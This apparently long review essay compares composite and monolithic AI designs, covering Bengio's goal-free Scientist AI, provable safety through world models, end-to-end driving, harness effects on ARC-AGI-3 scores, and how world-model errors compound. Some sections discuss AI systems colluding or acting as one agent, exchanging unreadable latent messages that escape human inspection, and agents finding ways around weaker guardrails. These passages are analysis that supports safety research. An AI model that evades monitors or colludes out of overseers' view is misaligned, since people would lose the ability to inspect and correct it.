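The algebra is correct, but it has little bearing on large networks. A network with billions of weights can use some of them for chess and others for translation, since the input usually shows which task is which. The proof assumes that no single setting of the weights is best for every task, but it doesn't show that the compromise has to be bad. The comparison is also uneven, because K specialists of the same size have K times as many weights in total.

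The second argument concerns the amount of data. If the full problem has D dimensions and the hardest subtask has only d, Liao and colleagues estimate the error after N training examples as

- single model: N^(−1/D)
- K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4, five specialists and a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.50 and the specialists' error is about 0.16, ignoring constants. A difference this large would allow smaller laboratories to compete by combining modest models.

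However, Liao and colleagues assume that real data lie on surfaces with few dimensions and that each specialist has to learn only its own surface, while the single model has to learn the entire 20-dimensional space, including regions where no data ever occur. Finding such surfaces is much of what a good encoder does. If the single model could find them too, its error would fall at a similar rate and the specialists would lose most of their advantage.

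A composite system also needs a router to send each task to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues argue that an intermediate number of specialists is best, because too few gives too little specialization and too many leads to routing mistakes. Their formula doesn't establish this, because the term that is supposed to shrink as specialists are added contains a factor of K, the number of specialists, and grows instead. It would shrink only if adding specialists also made the hardest subtask simpler, an effect the formula doesn't include.

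Many language models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a learned router inside the network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Liao and colleagues count the success of these models as evidence for their view. It is evidence for specialization, but developers train the router and the experts together on a single loss, so a monolithic design can also have specialized subnetworks.

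When agents work in sequence, their errors compound. Ten agents that each succeed 95% of the time have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. LeCun makes the same argument against language models. Liao and colleagues recommend putting critics after long chains to filter out accumulated errors, and adding votes or verification steps before critical decisions. Engineers can also use their analysis to find which connection amplifies mistakes the most, then rearrange the system without retraining every agent.

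They acknowledge research showing that multi-agent systems often fail, and blame badly designed connections. They add that most current frameworks are fixed pipelines "masquerading as true Agentic AI". This explanation may be right, but one could use it to excuse almost any failure.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related, testable claim. On CausalT5k, a test of causal reasoning, leading models scored at least 96% on a safety measure when questions concerned observed patterns, but only 20% to 75% when they concerned what would have happened under different circumstances. The gap was wider for more capable models. The paper predicts that scaling and reinforcement learning alone will not bring the two scores within 10 points of each other, but that an external system that checks and coordinates the model's reasoning will close most of the gap.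 A single model that closed the gap without this help would refute the claim.

### When many systems behave as one

Drexler denies that a collection of AI services would naturally turn into one powerful agent. There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and the agents may compete. A user can ask one service for a plan and its rival for a critique. Services that are fixed functions, always giving the same output for the same input, can't negotiate a secret deal with each other.

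This shows that a group of systems need not act as one agent, but it still could. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a complete AGI agent, and that agent-like behavior could emerge by accident. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can have goals that differ from those of their members. They also cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating directly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions between simple agents can produce a system that pursues goals, predicts outcomes and adapts far better than any of its members.

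Testing the parts separately can miss this. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to reduce staff costs and another to shorten waiting times. Each may pass its own tests, but together they could keep cutting the time nurses spend with patients, even though no one chose that goal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form.

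Separate parts still give people places to inspect the system and intervene, provided that the messages between the parts are readable. Competition could remove this advantage. If training the parts together makes them work better, companies will have a reason to merge them and let them exchange latent states instead of readable messages. The parts may also be less independent than they seem, since Tomašev and colleagues expect that many agents could be copies of one base model.

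### A scientist without goals

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence, have almost no ability to act, and have no goals. It would work in three steps:

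1. A world model takes in observations and proposes theories of what caused them, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language.
2. It gives each theory a probability based on the observations, so that several competing theories can stay in play.
3. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability of that answer by combining the theories.

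In standard notation, the last step is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

where X is the question, Y is the answer, and the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose cracks have appeared in a bridge. The world model gives a 60% probability to corrosion from road salt, 30% to overloaded trucks and 10% to faulty steel. An engineer asks whether the bridge will fail within a year if it stays open to trucks. If the chance of failure is 0.5% under the corrosion theory, 20% under the truck theory and 5% under the steel theory, the answer is 6.8%. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have answered 0.5%.

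Real questions would involve far too many theories to add up one by one, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. It could train on examples the world model generates, much as a Dyna agent trains on imagined steps, but it would learn to answer questions rather than choose actions.

The design also separates what people write from what is true. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence about its writer, who may be right, mistaken or lying, and would separately estimate whether the statement is true.

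Bengio and colleagues don't expect the system to develop goals, because every question has a single correct probability, given the world model. Training pushes the system toward that probability regardless of how the answer might affect the world. A prediction could still affect what it predicts. For example, an election forecast could discourage people from voting. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. The inference machine would also keep no memory between questions.

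If this works, extra computing power should make the system safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct ones, whereas it may help an agent find loopholes in its goal. But a trained network only approximates the correct probabilities, and it can be badly wrong about unfamiliar cases. A confident mistake about a bridge, for example, is dangerous even if the network has no hidden goal.

### From answers to actions

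One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a *guardrail* that checks other AI systems' proposed actions. If an agent proposed keeping the cracked bridge open and the highest acceptable risk was 1%, the guardrail would block the plan because it estimates the risk at 6.8%. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find a way around it. Research on systems without goals therefore has to keep up with research on agents, which attracts far more commercial interest.

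Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back the new observations and asking again. The hospital robot followed a similar loop, but its goal was in the cost function instead of the question. The researchers would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen for dangerous questions and answers, and they say laws and international treaties would also be necessary. Anyone who controlled the software could switch the screening off. Their design therefore offers more protection against a system developing its own goals than against people deliberately giving it harmful ones.

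Silver and Sutton would object that a system has to act to learn things nobody knows yet. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could help design experiments without having any goals. In the bridge case, it could work out that measuring the salt in the cracks would best distinguish between the theories, and engineers could take the measurement. This division of labor suits much of science, but it works much less well for a robot hand, which has to make many small corrections every second that no person could approve one by one.

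In the plan's short-term version, developers would fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate the risk of harm. In the long-term version, they would train a new system from scratch to avoid habits that language models pick up from imitating people and from reinforcement learning. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea. The 2025 paper sets out a research program and contains no test of the complete system, so its main safety claims are still theoretical.

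### Proofs about a world model

A guardrail of this kind estimates how likely harm is. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues aim for a guarantee, with three components. The first is a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. The third is a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check.

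Suppose an AI system controls a reservoir. In the world model, tomorrow's level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release, and the inflow is between 0 and 5 units a day. The specification requires the level to stay between 20 and 100. The controller releases 5 units a day when the level is above 50 and nothing otherwise. Above 50, the level can't rise, and it can't fall below 45 in one day. At 50 or less, it can't fall, and it can't rise above 55 in one day. A reservoir that starts within the limits will therefore stay within them. This proof covers every possible sequence of inflows, which testing could not do.

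Dalrymple and colleagues point out that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure. They argue that AI systems above some level of capability or risk should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to prove their systems do. They also think systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them.

But the proof is about the model of the reservoir, and the real one may behave differently. If storms bring 12 units a day, the level rises by 7 a day even when the controller releases its maximum of 5, and a reservoir that starts at 55 will pass 100 within a week. Engineers could include such storms in the model, but then no controller with that limit could meet the specification. Allowing for more possibilities in the model makes a guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain.

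Engineers can list most of what matters for a reservoir, but a general assistant would need a model of how people react to its advice and a mathematical definition of harm. Sutton's big world hypothesis applies here too, and Bengio concedes in his 2025 paper that it appears impossible to state formally what separates right from wrong without listing every case. Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the approach for specific applications such as electricity grids. The approach is much more plausible there, but success with a grid would not show that anyone could build a checkable model of everything an AGI might affect.

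### World models people can read

A verifier's work would be easier if the world model were a short computer program instead of millions of learned weights. This is one attraction of *symbolic AI*, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and code. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark for reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

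Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It improves its candidates by evolutionary search, guided by built-in pattern detectors for basic concepts, and keeps a range of possible answers. It favors short programs because a long one could simply store the examples without capturing anything they have in common. A person can read the winning program and see what rule it uses.

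AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger compare this with the top three results of the 2025 contest, but those entries were scored on a different, private set of puzzles. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won that contest, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The largest commercial models do far better on ARC-AGI-2, though at a much higher cost per puzzle. AlexNot's results are therefore good evidence that explicit programs can solve some unfamiliar problems very cheaply, but not that they can replace large networks.

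Its puzzles also suit a symbolic system unusually well, because they are clean grids whose rules draw on a few basic concepts, such as movement and counting. A version for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 exists only as a design sketch. Case and Danger recommend combining symbolic AI with neural networks rather than going back to purely symbolic AI. In a robot, for example, a neural network could identify the objects in a camera image while a readable program predicted how they would move. A verifier could check the program, but it would miss any mistake the network had made about what was in the image.

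## Whether joint training yields more capable systems than assembled parts

If a robot's neural network passes a list of objects to a human-readable program, the robot can plan using only what is on the list. Supporters of monolithic designs think this kind of information loss holds composite systems back, and that training the parts together removes it.

### What an interface throws away

Suppose a self-driving car has a separate perception module that reports an object only when it is more than 50% confident. A child is standing behind a parked van, and the module detects only a pair of shoes. It assigns a 30% chance to a pedestrian and reports nothing, so the planner drives on. If the penalty is 1,000 for hitting the child and 10 for slowing down, the planner should have slowed down, because the expected penalty for driving on is up to 0.3 × 1,000 = 300.

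Information theory has a general version of this point. Let X be the camera image, M the message that perception computes from it, and Y whatever the planner needs to know. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However clever the planner is, it can't recover from M what perception left out.

End-to-end training lets the planner's mistakes change the message. If the message m and the action a are single numbers, the chain rule gives the effect of a perception weight θ on the driving loss L:

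∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

When the car brakes too late, this gradient pushes perception to pass on more evidence about half-hidden people. A yes-or-no cutoff blocks this gradient, because a tiny change in θ almost never changes the answer, so the last factor in the chain rule is zero. Joint training also leads perception to reduce the errors that matter most for driving. A detector trained alone may be penalized as much for a one-meter error about a car 80 meters away as for the same error about a car 8 meters away.

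However, engineers could have protected the child without joint training by having the perception module pass on its 30% estimate. Passing more information between parts is a separate change from training them together, but many comparisons make both changes at once.

### What joint training costs

Tasks that share weights have to compromise, as in the average trap, and training on one can make another worse. Researchers call this *interference*. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses. A small training step of size η on the sum of the losses changes the second loss by about

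−η (g₁ · g₂ + ‖g₂‖²)

If two tasks have gradients g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1), then g₁·g₂ + ‖g₂‖² = −7 + 5 = −2, so the second task gets worse even though training includes it. Engineers therefore have to decide how much each task should count.

Parts trained together can also hide each other's faults. If a self-driving car's perception places every obstacle half a meter too far away, the planner can learn to brake half a meter early, and the car stops in the right place. If an engineer later corrects perception, the car will stop half a meter short. The team then has to test the whole system again, and probably retrain it, because testing perception alone on labeled images wouldn't reveal the problem.

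### The bitter lesson

People who accept these costs often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton points to a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. In 1997, for example, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Statistical methods likewise outperformed speech recognizers built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

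Sutton's bitter lesson is a reason not to let engineers choose what information perception passes to the planner, since a list of cars and lanes reflects a human idea of what matters. It doesn't imply that a system should be one network with one objective. Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and it is often a separate program that calls a learned network. A composite system could also follow the lesson if all its parts learned from enormous datasets. The lesson is about the long run, so it is a poor guide for a team with a fixed computing budget and a deadline.

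thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. An Anthropic employee commented that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". If the claim holds up, it favors broad training over narrow training. It doesn't show that the parts of a system should be trained together, because Fable controlled the robot through a *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions, whereas many purpose-built robot systems are networks trained end to end.

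### Driving with and without modules

Driving is a good test because modular and end-to-end systems do the same job. In a traditional modular system, separate stages detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers define what each stage passes to the next. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), kept similar stages but connected them with learned vectors and trained them together.

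Hu and colleagues compared several versions of their system. A planner trained without the other tasks had a collision rate of about 0.77%. When they trained all the tasks on shared features but didn't connect them, the rate rose to about 0.94%, which suggests that the tasks interfered with one another. It fell to about 0.43% in the full system, which let the planner use the other stages' results. This is good evidence for connecting the stages but weaker evidence for joint training, because they didn't test a version with the same connections and separately trained stages. They also froze the image encoder while training the planner, so planning errors never changed what the encoder extracted from the images.

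The test was also weak because it compared planned paths with recordings of human driving, so the car never had to deal with the results of its own decisions. Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network using only the car's recent motion, and no images, could get a lower average path error on the same data, although camera-based systems did better on collisions. On Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark in which the car drives through a simulator, UniAD successfully completed only about 16% of the routes.

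Hand-written planning was also still competitive in 2023, when a largely rule-based planner beat learned ones to win the nuPlan driving contest. But the contestants were given the positions of other road users, so the contest didn't measure how much a modular system loses between perception and planning.

End-to-end systems have since improved substantially. UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive was about 46 out of 100. SimLingo reached about 85 in 2025, and TransFuser v6 reached about 95 in *LEAD*, a paper published that December. But all three systems are end-to-end, so greater integration doesn't explain most of the improvement. *LEAD* attributes much of its own gain to better demonstrations. The simulated expert that produced the training data had access to information hidden from the student model's cameras, so the student had been learning to copy decisions based on information it didn't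 have.

In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo described a compromise between joint training and assembled parts. The parts of its model train together and exchange learned vectors, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path. This recovers some of the benefits of testing parts separately, though an object list can be correct while the vectors the planner uses are misleading.

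### Cutting the gradient

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the 2020 paper on DreamerV2, tested the agent by cutting one gradient at a time and leaving everything else in place. It found that DreamerV2 relied on reconstruction, as DreamerV3 does. Cutting the reward gradient left the agent's median score across Atari games about the same, at 168% of a human gamer's score compared with 164% for the full agent. Cutting the image gradient reduced it to 4%. The researchers suggested that features not tailored to past rewards may generalize better to new situations.

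Dreamer also keeps its world model fixed while the policy practices in it. The policy's errors therefore never change the model, and Dreamer is less jointly trained than its reputation as a single integrated agent suggests. MuZero's encoder, by contrast, learns only from reward, value and policy errors. However, EfficientZero, a 2021 version of MuZero, added a loss that trained the model to predict its own next latent state. EfficientZero learned each Atari game from two hours of play, and removing that loss cut its median score from 109% of human performance to 34%.

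These results suggest that passing the goal's gradient back to the encoder matters most when the encoder has no other good training signal. Whether it helps to train the encoder together with the predictor is a separate question. LeWorldModel's mixed results against DINO-WM don't settle it, because DINO-WM's frozen encoder is much larger and was already trained on a huge collection of images.

### One model in two harnesses

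ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, shows how much a system's abilities can depend on what surrounds the network. At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions, and it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the agent's action count with a human baseline, so guessing until something works lowers the score.

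ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

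OpenAI had already explained why such settings matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports a test of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history nearly tripled the score and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

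Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and plans inside it. The table compares the setups, though scores on the public games aren't directly comparable with those on the semi-private ones.

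| Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, history summarized | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.35%, self-reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Schema's score is the least certain. ARC Prize hasn't verified it, and Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Still, an explicit world model outside the network appears to have helped a great deal, which is encouraging for composite designs. But extra components don't always help. ARC Prize (2026), an announcement of contest winners, reports that one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

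The same network chose the actions behind both of Astra's scores, and the adapter didn't add a specialist, so the gap between the scores isn't evidence that assembled parts beat an integrated system. If anything, the gap fits the argument for integration, because under the Standard harness, what Astra has learned reaches its later steps through a narrow interface. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the adapter is closer to Astra's training conditions.

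Astra also blurs the distinction because it is a single network that can assemble a composite system when a task needs one. In a further test where it could run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed top scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't separate the harnesses, so these scores don't show how much of the progress came from the networks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out a similar confusion at Astra's launch, when people widely compared its 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The games also have fixed rules and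 no element of chance, so a program that predicts them is much easier to write than one that predicts a street or a kitchen.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a harder test, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robot arms. New control software let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response from the model. With the same limit on model calls, it succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts instead of 5 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The sample is small, but the difference in time is large.

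The humanoid benchmark tested assembled systems, in which a language model controlled a simulated robot by writing code and a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine language models tested earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, mainly because grasping was difficult. Joint training of vision and hand control might help, since a grasp needs constant small corrections, but the benchmark didn't include a jointly trained robot system for comparison.

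### The missing experiment

A fair experiment would hold the data, total computation, network size and tasks equal and vary only the integration. It would need four versions of the same system:

| | Parts trained separately | Parts trained together |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable messages between parts** | A traditional modular system | Messages keep their format, but training improves their content |
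| **Learned vectors between parts** | A wide interface without shared gradients | A monolithic system |

If the two versions with learned vectors performed equally well, the advantage would come from the wider interface, and engineers could keep training the parts separately. If both jointly trained versions did well, engineers could keep the readable messages. The results would show that capability depends on both joint training and learned vectors only if the monolithic system clearly outperformed the other three versions.

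Researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes, because interference may shrink as networks grow and, according to Sutton's lesson, hand-designed interfaces will fall further behind as computation increases. They should also test the systems on tasks left out of training, since an advantage limited to familiar roads would be weak evidence that joint training helps produce a general agent. A driving simulator would be a practical place to start, because all four versions could drive the same routes and each version's mistakes would affect the situations it met next.

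## What happens when the model is wrong or the world changes

Even the best of those four driving systems would plan using predictions that are sometimes wrong. A world model learns from limited data, and a car will eventually meet a road, vehicle or driver unlike any in that data. An error that looks harmless in a single prediction can cause a crash, because errors grow over a rollout and planners tend to pick plans that the model scores too highly.

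### How small errors grow

Suppose a model's prediction for one step is never off by more than e. The next step of the rollout starts from a slightly wrong state, so the old error carries over and a new one joins it. How much the old error matters depends on the environment's sensitivity L, the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two nearby states. If dₜ is the error after t steps, then

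dₜ₊₁ ≤ L × dₜ + e

Over H steps, this adds up to

error after H steps ≤ e × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply e × H when L is 1. The table gives this limit for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Sensitivity L | Example | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | A parcel on a conveyor belt | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | A pole balanced on its end | 0.26 | 1.87 |

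When L is 1.2, halving the one-step error halves the limit, but cutting the rollout from 20 steps to 10 divides it by about seven. In unstable situations, a shorter rollout can therefore help more than a moderately better model.

Real errors often stay below the limit because some cancel out. However, the formula assumes that e holds in every state. A rollout that has drifted can reach states unlike any in the training data, where the model's next error may be much larger than 0.01.

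Training can make a model less sensitive to its own earlier errors. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a planet's path one position at a time. They added noise to the earlier positions in the training data, so the networks learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs, and their long forecasts became more stable. This reduces compounding prediction errors but does not eliminate them, and Zidan and colleagues still count them among the field's persistent challenges.

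### Why searching harder can backfire

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans. The model's score for each plan is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical error of 1). The model is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one the model overrates most. On average, that plan looks about 2.5 units better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the gap is about 3.9 units.

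The agent loses nothing here, because all the plans are equally good. But if these 100 plans are worth 0 and we add one worth 2, which the model scores correctly, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the worthless plans will score above 2. The planner will then choose a worthless plan.

The problem gets worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose its typical error is 1 unit for each of 90 familiar plans and 3 units for each of 10 unfamiliar ones. The best-looking familiar plan will seem about 2.5 units better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 4.6. So the planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan, even though only a tenth of the plans are.

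A planner can choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them, which researchers call *model exploitation*. Planning by gradient descent, as LeCun proposes, doesn't avoid this, because the planner has access only to the predicted cost, which can fall when the real cost doesn't. Giving the planner more time may just let it exploit larger errors.

### Winning an imagined game

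The best-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A tiny controller then learned to play entirely within the game simulated by these predictions.

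In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the controller could sometimes move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as playing the model instead of the game.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's system, the controller received the predicting network's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made the model's flaws easier to find. Dreamer's policy also acts on its world model's internal state, so a shared representation may make the agent more capable but also make the model's flaws easier to exploit.

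Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by adding randomness. Their model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controlled how widely the simulation sampled from that range. They trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
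| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores did worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, unreliable tricks no longer helped, and the controller beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. Scores still varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 at this setting, the best one. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find out which temperature worked best, which would be much harder if a failed test could wreck a car.

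Exploitation explains only part of the low-temperature results. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the simulation almost never sampled the futures in which a fireball appears, so the controller gained nothing by dodging. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the paper, suggests that exploitation may be why many earlier projects learned a model but didn't completely replace the real environment with it.

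### Accuracy in the wrong places

Making a model more accurate on average doesn't always help. Suppose a delivery robot spends 99% of its time in corridors and 1% near stairs. Model A is off by 2 centimeters everywhere. Model B is off by 1 centimeter in corridors and 50 centimeters near stairs, so its average error is about 1.5 centimeters. Model B is more accurate on average, but a robot that relies on it may fall down the stairs.

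Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs to make good decisions. In their simulated control tasks, models that predicted the next step better did not reliably lead to better control. Lambert and colleagues also altered a model so that it predicted recorded data about as well as before, but the planner using it got much lower rewards.

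Value equivalence, the idea behind MuZero, is one response, but it has limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Grimm and colleagues showing that the more policies and value functions a model has to be right about, the fewer models qualify. In the limit, only an exact model of the environment does. An agent that has to pursue almost any goal therefore can't safely leave much of the environment out of its model.

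MuZero also falls short of value equivalence in practice. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained it to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment actually gave. The predictions were almost perfect for very short sequences, but the error grew as the sequences got longer, even when MuZero followed its usual behavior.

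The errors were larger for actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious weakness because planning is meant to find something better than the agent's current behavior.

MuZero's policy normally guides its search toward promising actions. When He and colleagues let the search explore without this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. It worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task, but much less well than the same search with the true model. Besides saving time, the policy therefore keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

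These planning tests understate how well MuZero plays, because He and colleagues replaced its value network with rollouts to isolate the model. In normal use, planning clearly beat acting from the policy alone. The study covers only one kind of model, and He and colleagues suspect that also training a model to predict observations might help it generalize when data is scarce. The results suggest that MuZero improves by making small changes to familiar behavior and then learning from real games. Over millions of games, these changes can still add up to a new style of play.

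### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Implicit world models can have similar gaps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each network had to produce the turns from a given starting point to a destination. Its next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations more than 90% of the time.

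By these measures, the networks seemed to have learned the map, but they often accepted different continuations from the same intersection depending on how the taxi had got there. A driver's options should be the same whichever route they took. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from one network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

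They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The table shows how often the network still produced a valid route for different chances of a random detour at each turn.

| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
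| Random trips | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The third network, trained on random trips, did far better, probably because its training data included taxis in many places where no efficient driver would go. It also had about 30 times as many training sequences as the first network and far more weights. But the second network handled detours no better than the first, even though it had ten times as much data and was as large as the third. The variety of trips therefore seems to matter more than their number or the network's size.

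These networks had learned only one kind of task, so their failures don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. But the usual tests revealed almost nothing about the problem, which is worrying for an agent's designers.

In Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the task was to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have found this easy, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

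F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predicted forces fitted a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The network had learned to predict how orbits continue without learning a general law that it could apply to a new task.

Networks trained on Othello had a related weakness. They tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves, and a network needs to know only those moves to predict a legal one. Networks whose behavior depended more on the full board also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them to answer new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces.

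Design choices may explain part of the orbit result. Vafa's network represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and trained with noise to keep long forecasts stable. When their network was given a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had. When it was given only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

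This shows that a general-purpose network can learn the right law with modest help. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law and chose restrictions to suit it. A window short enough to encourage Newtonian physics would be a poor choice for a robot that has to remember what is behind a closed door. For most of what a general agent has to learn, nobody will know in advance which restrictions are right.

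### Robots in new surroundings

Robot tests since 2025 have had mixed results. V-JEPA 2-AC worked in new laboratories, but its developers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. Camera position mattered because the model had to infer the direction of each movement from the image, which is difficult when the robot's base is out of view.

Camera angle also matters for robots that don't plan with a world model. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested policies that turn images and instructions into actions. Their success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position.

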